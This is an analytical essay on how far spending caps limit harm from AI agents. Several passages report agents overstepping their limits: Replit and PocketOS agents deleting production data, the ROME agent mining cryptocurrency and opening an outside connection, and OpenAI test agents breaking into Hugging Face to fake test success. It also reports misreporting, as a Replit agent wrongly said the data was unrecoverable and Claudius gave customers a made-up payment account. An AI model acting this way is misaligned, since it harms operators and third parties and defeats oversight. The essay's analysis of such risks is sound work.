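In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. By the agent's count, which Tom's Hardware quotes, it wiped records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's claim to have "destroyed months of work in seconds". The agent is the only source for how long the deletion took and not a very reliable one, since it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he later did.

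Lemkin had posted about his spending shortly before the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 subscription, and "another $200+" in a single day. If those figures don't overlap, he had spent more than $800. A $500 cap would therefore have stopped the agent before it deleted anything, but only by luck, because an agent can just as easily delete a database on its first day. Lemkin also wrote that he wasn't mad about the cost, so he might well have raised the cap and continued.

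The second deletion did more damage to other people. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment in April 2026 when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by using an access key it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. A single request deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

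The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of any booking made in the previous three months. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The lasting loss was therefore the time and business lost in the meantime.

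Crane wrote that every Railway key gave full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, disputes this and lists several narrower kinds, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, matching the one its dashboard already had.

Crane doesn't report what the agent spent, but it can't have been much. If the agent made 20 model calls, each with 100,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $25 per million, the session would have cost $10.50, including about 53 cents for the call that produced the deletion. A cap low enough to stop the agent in time would have been too low for the routine task it was doing.

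Only the second case, at PocketOS, clearly harmed third parties. Lemkin was the operator and bore most of the loss himself. The rental businesses hadn't chosen the agent that deleted their bookings, and the people collecting cars had probably never heard of PocketOS.

Newer reports describe similar accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, is about the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge*. The backups also failed, so the editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage. A newspaper's unnamed sources blame an agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor". TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. We can't tell from these cases how often agents delete things, because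 news outlets rarely report on agents that work without incident.

### Theft from smart contracts in simulation

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A flaw in one can let a stranger take the money, so researchers can measure in dollars how much damage an agent could do. In a project with Anthropic in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues assembled SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave agents built on ten models up to an hour to steal from simulated copies of these contracts.

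With eight attempts per contract, the ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models may have been trained on accounts of the original thefts. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at thefts that took place after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value.

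The costs come from a separate scan of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Running the GPT-5 agent once on every contract cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per run. It found two exploitable contracts worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218, or $109 per exploitable contract. The profit could have been much larger at another time, because one of the two contracts would have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, compared with about $2,500 on the day of the test.

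Both flaws were real, although the thefts were simulated. A friendly hacker rescued the money in one contract before anyone stole it. A real attacker took about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agents found its flaw.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the test with 12 thefts reported so far that year (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. They don't give the cost per run. They also report that the simulated takings of Anthropic's newest models have been doubling every 0.7 months, measured by release date, but with only 12 targets, one large contract can change the trend considerably.

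The simulations may overstate what an agent with a small wallet could steal. Each agent began with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, and some thefts may need money up front, although some blockchain lenders reduce this obstacle by offering very large loans that the borrower repays within the same transaction. The agents were also told to steal, so the tests measure their ability to steal, not their inclination. An operator who wants an agent to steal has no reason to set a low cap as long as the thefts pay for themselves, so only a limit imposed by someone else would restrain that operator.

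### Harm per dollar spent

Dividing the harm by the agent's spending gives a rough measure of how little protection a cap provides. For the deletions, this requires some guesses, here that the Replit deletion took $2,000 worth of Lemkin's time and that 20 rental businesses each lost $500 in the PocketOS case. For GPT-5's $1.12 million theft from a contract called FPC, the spending in the table is an estimate, assuming eight runs at the average price in the scan. For Mythos Preview, the estimate uses a deliberately high $1,000 for each of 96 runs.

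| Case | Spending | Harm | Harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, including earlier work | About $800 | $2,000 (assumed) | $2.50 |
| PocketOS | $10.50 (assumed) | $10,000 (assumed) | About $950 |
| Scan of 2,849 contracts | $3,476 | $3,694 | $1.06 |
| Only the two successful runs in the scan | $2.44 (at the average price) | $3,694 | About $1,500 |
| GPT-5 on FPC | $9.76 (assumed) | $1.12 million | About $115,000 |
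| Mythos Preview on 12 contracts | $96,000 (assumed) | $35 million | About $365 |

The two rows for the scan describe the same thefts but differ by a factor of more than 1,400. Spending on failed attempts also counts toward a cap, so the lower figure is fairer for an agent that has to search for a target. The higher figure applies to an agent that already has a target. The FPC and Mythos Preview figures are closer to this second case, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew were vulnerable.

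The harm an agent can do per dollar spent has no evident upper limit. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between how complex a contract was and how much attackers took from it. The loss depended mainly on how much money the contract held. In November 2025, for example, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer. If an agent did the same for $100, the harm would be $1.2 million per dollar. Similarly, deleting a database that a hospital depends on needn't take more tokens than deleting a list of test users.

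### What a limit on attempts achieves

A defender of caps can reply that most attempts fail, and that a cap limits how many an agent can make. As a rough formula,

> expected harm = (cap ÷ cost per attempt) × chance that an attempt does harm × average loss when it does

At $1.22 a run, a $100 cap pays for 81 runs. If the agent picked 81 of the 2,849 contracts at random, it would have about a 5.6% chance of trying at least one of the two vulnerable ones. The expected theft would be about $105, compared with $3,694 for an agent that could afford the whole scan, so the cap would have prevented 97% of the expected harm. A cap should work similarly against other harms that need many attempts. Where harm and spending grow together, as with the accounting agent that disrupted live transactions, a cap that takes effect quickly limits both.

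The protection weakens quickly if the agent can choose its targets better. If a cheap preliminary check let it discard nine in ten contracts while keeping both vulnerable ones, the same 81 runs would have about a 49% chance of including at least one of the two. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to narrow their searches like this, so they treat their own cost as roughly an upper bound.

A limit on attempts does very little to prevent harm that takes only one attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related weakness in their own software, which limits an agent's attempts and checks the result of each. Some of the checks only looked for faults, so an agent that deleted the file it was supposed to correct would have passed on the first attempt. They found 47 checks with defects of this kind in software they had already released.

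A cap can still lower the chance of an accident, because an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to do serious damage. Suppose one call in 100,000 deletes something important, and each call costs 50 cents. An agent with a $100 cap can make 200 calls, so its risk is about 0.2%, and halving the cap halves the risk. But if 1,000 operators run such agents up to their caps, we should expect about two deletions, and the caps don't limit how much data each one destroys.

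### The same cap buys more as prices fall

A fixed dollar cap also allows more model use as prices fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. A $100 cap would pay for about 3.3 million tokens at the earlier price and more than 200 million at the later one. This comparison doesn't adjust for improvements in the models, and researchers who do adjust for them get widely different results.

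*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI had earlier found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use. If the price per token halves but a model uses twice as many tokens on each task, the same cap covers no more tasks than before.

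Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. The price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but didn't fall at all in the last six months. The data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task, though Emberson and Roodman (2026), whom Zhu cites, estimate that this price has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

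Zhu's index and the faster estimates disagree less directly than they seem to, because the index covers models across the whole market, whereas the faster estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that can reach a given standard. Zhu's figures per task cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data, and Zhu accepts that they can't be used to test the faster decline. They also don't show that prices per task have stayed the same.

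The table applies several of these rates to the smart-contract scan, assuming that the work itself doesn't change.

| Yearly fall in price | Runs that $100 buys after a year | Time until $100 pays for the whole scan |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 13 | About 1,070 | 1.4 years |
| By a factor of 10 | About 820 | 1.5 years |
| By a factor of 5 | About 410 | 2.2 years |
| By 40% | About 136 | 7 years |
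| None | 81 | Never |

On the faster estimates, a cap that once prevented 97% of the expected theft would prevent none of it within about two years. How quickly the cap loses its effect depends largely on whether the operator changes models. According to Zhu, the price of a given model falls by only about 7% a year, and most of the improvement comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. If the operator keeps using the same model, $100 would buy about 88 runs after a year.

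Some operators will instead move to the most capable model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running these models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, $100 would buy only 4 to 27 runs after a year, but each would be more likely to succeed. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. Across four generations of Claude models, Xiao and colleagues found the median number of tokens per successful theft fell by 70.2%, so the same number of tokens produced about 3.4 times as many thefts.

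An operator could lower the cap as prices fall. If the price of a task falls by a factor of five each year, a $100 cap should become $20 after one year and $4 after two. This needn't interfere with legitimate work, since that gets cheaper too. But a cap that no longer interrupts anything is easy to forget, so many operators probably won't lower theirs. A limit on the number of risky actions, such as messages sent or files deleted, doesn't need to be adjusted as prices fall.

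### Who pays the victims

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell studied people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. They are "judgment-proof" because a court judgment against them is worth little. Since they can't lose more than they own, they have too little reason to be careful.

Suppose an operator could spend $300 on separate backups and narrower access keys, and that this would cut the chance of a $10,000 loss to other people from 10% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by $900, so the safeguards are worth buying. An operator who has to pay for any harm they cause will buy them if

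> cost of safeguards < fall in the chance of harm × the smaller of (harm, operator's assets)

If the operator has $50,000 in assets, safeguards that cost $300 save them an expected $900. If the operator has only $1,000, they can't lose more than that, so the safeguards save them an expected $90 and they have no financial reason to buy them. In this example, the safeguards save the operator more than they cost only if the operator has more than about $3,300 in assets.

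Giving an agent a $100 wallet doesn't by itself make the operator judgment-proof. An agent generally can't own property or be sued, so a victim would make a claim against the operator or another company involved, and an operator with $50,000 could lose all of it. Operators may mistake the cap for the most the agent can cost them and buy fewer safeguards. In the PocketOS case, the rental businesses' most obvious claim would probably be against PocketOS. Whether PocketOS could then recover money from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic would depend on its contracts and the law. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

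A small wallet protects the operator at the victims' expense if victims can't claim anything beyond it. Someone could set up a company whose only asset is an agent's $100 wallet. The owners usually wouldn't be liable for the company's debts, though courts make exceptions. If the agent then caused a $3,694 loss, the victims would recover at most $100, or less than 3%. They might get nothing, because the agent could have spent the $100 on tokens before anyone noticed the harm. Lowering the cap would reduce both the number of attempts and the amount the company could lose.

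Shavell found that the problem is milder if people are liable only when they have been careless. People who take reasonable precautions then owe nothing, which gives them more reason to take those precautions. In the example, the dividing line falls from about $3,300 to $3,000. Victims of accidents that happen despite those precautions receive nothing under this rule.

Liability insurance can pay victims, and it can also encourage care if the insurer can check what precautions the operator takes. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, $10,000 of cover in the example would cost $1,000 without the safeguards and $100 with them. The operator would save $900 in premiums by spending $300 on the safeguards, even if they owned almost nothing. If the insurer couldn't tell which operators had the safeguards, it would charge them all the same. Victims would still get paid, but the insured operator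 would have no financial reason to buy the safeguards.

Operators with few assets are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to protect money they don't have. With $1,000 in assets and the safeguards in place, the operator faces an expected loss of only $10, so a $100 policy looks like a bad deal. The law could make insurance compulsory, as many countries do for drivers, or require a deposit that only victims can claim. The deposit would set a minimum on the money available for compensation. An operator could combine the deposit with a cap by giving the agent $100 and keeping $10,000 in an account the agent can't use.

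Insurance policies and deposits cover losses only up to a limit. A $10,000 deposit, for example, would cover almost none of a $35 million theft. Neither helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. Xiao and colleagues couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one vulnerable contract because people can use blockchains anonymously, and a thief can hide in the same way. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, by contrast, protects customers' data even if nobody can identify the agent's operator or the operator has no money.

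## Computing power taken without payment

A cap on an agent's account limits what the agent can buy but doesn't stop it from taking computing power without paying. Developers have reported two cases of agents gaining computing power or access at someone else's expense. One agent mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its own training, and hundreds of others attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Thieves with stolen keys have also run up bills of tens of thousands of dollars on other people's accounts. Caps on those accounts would also limit each theft, even if the thief had no budget.

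### The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a model for running agents. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. During these attempts, the agent could run code on Alibaba Cloud machines. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, says the agent diverted some of the graphics processors provided for training to mining cryptocurrency, or earning digital coins by doing large numbers of calculations. It also opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested or required for its tasks.

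Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the team's training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

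This is fairly good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but the account omits the number of processors, the duration, the currency and the cost. It also doesn't identify who would have received the coins or establish that the agent earned any. The text of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent only as "attempting" to mine. The team doesn't reproduce the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent worked out that processors can earn money or repeated something from its training data.

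The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. Mining would be instrumental in Bostrom's sense if the proceeds helped the agent with some goal, but the team does not report that the agent used or tried to use them.

The developers paid for the mining, because the agent used capacity they had already set aside. Suppose they rent 100 processors at $2 an hour each and expect training to take 1,000 hours, for a total of $200,000. If the agent diverts 5% of the capacity throughout, training takes about 1,053 hours and costs about $210,500. A hard cap of $200,000 would stop training when it was about 95% complete, after the mining had used $10,000 worth of processor time. The bill would look normal until then, because the processors cost $200 an hour whatever they are used for.

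Axios reports that the team responded by tightening restrictions on the model. According to *Let It Flow*, the team also built training examples in which an agent meets a security hazard during an ordinary task and chooses a safe way to finish.

### What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack software through a specified flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

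OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, both published reports on 26 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

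According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained administrator-level access to a group of its machines, and copied internal passwords and four private code repositories. They also used resources belonging to others. The table includes load balancers that agents running on a different internal model created on 19 July, after the attack had ended. Neither report breaks down the costs, so the right-hand column is partly inferred.

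| What the agents used | Who presumably paid |
|---|---|
| 41 Hugging Face workers | Hugging Face |
| A container (an isolated software environment) at the cloud company Modal | The Modal customer who had rented it |
| A storage account at a company OpenAI doesn't name | The account's owner, or the company |
| Load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account | OpenAI |
| The models themselves | OpenAI |

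The computing power was probably worth little. If each worker cost $1 an hour and the agents had all 41 for two days, the total was about $2,000. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The more serious losses were the passwords and private data, which have no obvious price, and the work of securing the systems again.

Neither OpenAI's account of the intrusion nor METR's main findings mention a limit on money. The agents did have token limits. OpenAI gave them a range of reasoning allowances, some far larger than its customers can get, and found that agents with more reasoning tokens were generally more likely to join the board. Smaller allowances might have kept more of them off it. METR found that activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, partly because the attack had produced little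 of use to them. Nobody has explained why the runs ended, but a budget that stopped the agents would presumably have had a similar effect.

A budget cap would have had to stop the agents quickly. They went from running code on a single worker to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a cap based on day-old billing data could easily have taken effect too late.

A separate budget for each agent also has less effect when agents share what they find. METR describes agents recruiting others that had "little budget remaining" to take part in experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. An agent near its limit had little left to lose, and the rest of the group could use the results. Some gains also outlasted the agents that made them. On 19 July, the agents that created the load balancers regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems using material left over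 from the earlier activity.

A shortage of money or computing power doesn't seem to have motivated the attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fake a success. The incident therefore shows that agents may take other people's resources when an impossible task gives them a reason to, but not that they seek resources in general. The conditions were also unusual. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when run with the instructions and software its customers get.

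Outside investigators checked these events, but their review was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The account of the load balancers therefore relies on OpenAI's word. METR also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long.

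### What a stolen key buys

The agents at Hugging Face used passwords and keys that people had accidentally left public. Thieves do the same for money, and their victims' bills give a better idea of what one key is worth, though they aren't evidence of what agents tend to do.

According to a LinkedIn post by the consultant Tobias Schmidt, an agency owed AWS $14,000 after one day of stolen Bedrock use. It had expected a bill of under $100. InfoQ, which reported the case, doesn't name the agency.

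A Reddit user called RatonVaquero reported a larger bill in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The user's company normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, but its account ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, adds that the company was a team of three developers in Mexico and that the theft took place on 11 and 12 February 2026. They said Google had not reduced the bill. Later reports repeat the Reddit post, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

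Thieves can quickly make money from this kind of access. Krebs on Security (2024) describes attackers who sold other criminals access to AI models through stolen cloud accounts, while the owners received the bills. The security firm Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. Mining cryptocurrency on stolen accounts is slower, according to InfoQ, because the thief first has to set up machines and may wait days for a return. In another case that Sysdig investigated, an intruder used a victim's AWS account both to call models on Bedrock and to start machines for training a model.

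### Caps on the victims' accounts

Rented computing power always appears on somebody's bill. A defender of caps can therefore argue that they should be judged as a system covering every account, including those an agent might steal from. If all of them had caps, then

> total taken ≤ sum, over the accounts used, of (unspent part of the cap + overshoot)

This formula doesn't include the taker's own budget, so the limit works equally well against a person, an agent with $100 and an agent with nothing. In the Mexican case, the thief spent an average of about $1,715 an hour. With $200 left under a cap that took ten minutes to take effect, the company would have lost about $486 instead of $82,314. (Google announced its project caps about a month later.) The company would also have lost its own access to Gemini, probably until the next month, but that seems much better than facing bankruptcy.

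In practice, caps have protected some victims less well. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes a customer named Danan, who saw $5,000 of charges arrive in five minutes. He was charged $10,138 in total, although he said he had spending caps, and Google refused to refund him. At $1,000 a minute, a ten-minute delay allows $10,000 of charges over the cap, so a small cap could have worked as Google describes and still left him with roughly this bill.

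The Australian consultant who temporarily owed about $18,400 had a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of about $1,400, according to Tom's Hardware. The thief's roughly 60,000 requests cost about 31 cents each, so the cap should have stopped them after about 4,600. The automatic account upgrade during the theft may explain why it didn't.

Many victims also had no reason to set a cap, because they didn't know they had anything to limit. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a relative of the owners of a small Brazilian tyre shop describes a $14,000 bill. The shop's Google Maps key had gained access to Gemini without warning. An automated alert came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. Another customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blames a key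 created in 2018, years before Gemini existed. Google can protect such customers by setting a low limit in advance, as it does with the $250 ceiling for new paying accounts.

### Computers that send no bill

The argument doesn't work for computers that the victim owns. In the opening example, an agent used $300 worth of a university's machine time without permission. At $2 an hour, that is 150 hours. If the university owns the machine and the extra work draws 0.7 kilowatts, the agent adds 105 kilowatt-hours to the electricity bill, or about $16 at 15 cents each. Nobody would notice this on a campus bill, and there is no account for the machine time on which to set a cap. The limit is instead

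> machine-hours taken ≤ machines the agent can reach × hours until someone stops it

Twenty machines used for 30 days would provide 14,400 hours, worth $28,800 at the same price. The same problem arises with machines rented for a fixed fee. The processors in the ROME case were similar, since they were already running for the training.

An owner can create something like a bill by giving each user an allowance of machine-hours and refusing further work once it runs out. An agent that stole a student's password would get only what was left of the student's allowance. But in the ROME case, such a system would probably have recorded the mining as training, because it ran on processors assigned to training. An agent with administrator access, like some of those at OpenAI, might also be able to change the records or bypass the system. Monitoring what the machines do, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall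 did, doesn't depend on anyone charging for their use.

### Many small thefts

Even where there is a bill, a cap on each account doesn't limit the number of accounts. Smaller thefts are easy to find on Google's forum. One customer reports losing about $2,200 through a key that leaked from a small personal app, and another reports about $3,700 in unauthorised charges and a stalled billing dispute. According to *Google's $82,000 wake-up call* (2026), the security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 exposed Google keys that still worked.

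If a thief could use all of these keys and took $14,000 with each, as in the tyre shop's case, the total would be about $40 million. The table shows how far caps would reduce this total if the thief spent at the same rate on every account as in the Mexican case.

| Left under each account's cap | Total with a ten-minute delay | Total with a one-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1.39 million | $654,000 |
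| $20 | $876,000 | $139,000 |

Caps would prevent more than 96% of the loss in every case. With a ten-minute delay in enforcement, though, cutting the remaining allowance to a tenth reduces the total loss under caps by only 37%, because the thief then takes most of it after reaching the cap but before the cap is enforced. Enforcing the caps within a minute would save more than cutting the allowance. If 5% of the accounts had no cap and lost $14,000 each, those 143 accounts would lose about $2 million, more than all the capped accounts together.

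A thief who has to steal from many accounts is also more likely to get caught. To take $1 million at $486 an account, a thief would need more than 2,000 accounts. If each theft had a 1% chance of exposing the thief, the thief would almost certainly be caught before finishing. But small thefts may be much less risky, since a customer who usually pays $180 might not question an extra $20.

This protection is weakest against an agent that needs only a little more than it has. The earlier agent with a $100 cap and a task that needs $300 of computing is $200 short, so a single stolen key would be enough if the owner's account had $200 left under its cap. A self-replicating agent might want to keep one $2-an-hour machine running for a month, which costs $1,440, and it would need eight such accounts to cover that. The caps reset every month, so the same eight accounts could pay for the machine again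 the next month unless their owners had noticed.

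## Whether an agent can pay its own way: shop trials and self-replication tests

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs can keep running indefinitely without stealing or using up the budget its operator gave it. If it earns more, it can rent more machines. Agents have earned little in trials so far, and in some trials something other than money kept them from getting more computing power.

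### How long a balance lasts

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and rents a machine for $20 an hour, the price of ten of the processors in the ROME example. If it earns nothing, the money lasts 50 hours. If it earns something, each hour reduces the balance only by the difference between cost and income, so

> running time = balance ÷ (hourly cost − hourly income)

| Hourly income | Running time on $1,000 |
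|---|---|
| $0 | 50 hours |
| $10 | 100 hours |
| $15 | 200 hours |
| $19 | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks |
| $20 or more | No limit |

Extra income extends an agent's running time most when the agent is close to breaking even. The first $10 an hour adds only 50 hours, while going from $15 to $19 an hour adds 800. Halving the balance halves every figure in the table except the last, so a small balance restrains an agent that loses money but not one that reliably covers its costs.

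A small deposit still makes bad luck more dangerous. An agent that breaks even on average will fail if it has no customers for 50 hours, or for 25 hours if it started with $500. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that fund themselves, therefore has them keep reserves for bad spells and failures.

An agent that earned $25 an hour would save $5 an hour. After 200 hours it could start a copy of itself on a second machine and give it $1,000. If every copy earned as much, the number of agents would double every 200 hours and pass 1,000 in about 12 weeks, all from one deposit of $1,000. This assumes there are enough customers for all of them, which is doubtful.

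An operator can instead limit how much leaves the account each month. The monthly caps that OpenAI and Google offer work this way, whereas an agent can refill a prepaid balance with its income. With a cap of $1,000 a month, the agent gets 50 hours on the $20-an-hour machine, even if it earns $50,000 that month. Running the machine for a full 30 days would cost $14,400.

The ceiling limits an agent's spending only if its income has to pass through the capped account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that receives customers' payments in a digital wallet it controls and pays for its model and machines from that wallet. If such an agent costs $20 an hour to run and earns $15, it needs only $5 an hour from the operator's account, so a $1,000 monthly ceiling allows 200 hours instead of 50. If it earns $20 an hour, it needs nothing from the operator, and the ceiling has no effect.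 An operator who wants the limit to hold should therefore collect the income and not give the agent its own wallet.

### Project Vend

The best-documented attempts by agents to earn money took place in small shops. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs let an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

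According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius lost money running its shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

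A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock.

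Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent.

The amounts were small. In one message, the chief executive set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and reported $2,649.20 so far. It also demanded a margin of at least 50%. If Claudius had exactly met both targets, it would have made $7,500 before other costs, or about $3.40 an hour, enough to pay for one of the historian's $2-an-hour machines but not the $20 one. Anthropic doesn't give the model's own cost, so it is unclear whether the profits would have covered even that.

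More profit wouldn't have given Claudius more computing power. Anthropic never let it use a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and kept it out of bad deals. In one case, both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

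The customers also had a large effect on the results, and an agent that sells to strangers is likely to meet some who try to take its money. Anthropic noticed its employees tiring of pressing Claudius for deals and lent it to the Wall Street Journal newsroom for a tougher test. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

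### A shop with rent and staff

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office fridge had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. The most informative for the running-time formula is Andon Market in San Francisco, which an agent called Luna has managed since April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a debit card and the task of making a profit. Luna orders stock, sets prices and plans the shifts of three human employees.

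After about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in around $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its starting money left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the model, which is about $5.50 an hour for an agent that works around the clock. At that price, an agent with $1,000 and no income could run for about 180 hours, or seven and a half days.

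Luna's revenue was just enough to cover the model bill, which left nothing for goods, staff or rent. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the rent alone at $7,500 a month, nearly twice the shop's average monthly revenue of $4,000.

By etailment's figures, the account shrank by a little under $8,000 a month, and at that rate the remaining money would last another seven or eight months. If Luna also had to pay for its model, it would last about five months. The founders plan to keep the shop open for its full three-year lease, so they will need to add money unless it starts earning much more. If they do, Luna will have a soft budget of the kind Kornai described.

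The two reports differ on how much Luna lost. Entrepreneur, relaying the New York Times, wrote that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, a much larger loss than etailment gives for five months. The higher figure might include the model bill, which would bring etailment's loss to nearly $60,000. Or one report may have confused the loss with the balance, since a loss of $38,000 would leave $62,000.

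Some costs may not appear in either figure. If the revenue went into Luna's account, the shop spent roughly $12,000 a month. After rent, this would leave about $4,500 for stock and the wages of three people, which seems too little for San Francisco. Andon Labs may therefore be paying some of the shop's other costs as well as the cost of the model.

Part of the loss came from how Luna managed the shop. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and didn't object any of the 27 times employees arrived late. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

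Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, approves of Luna's kindness to the staff but told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Anthropic similarly suspects that Claudius made many of its mistakes because it was trained to be helpful. If they are right, operators may be able to increase an agent's income not only by using a better model but also by choosing one that treats people less considerately. Such an agent would be riskier to leave alone with money.

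### Earnings in simulation

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the vending business, called Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

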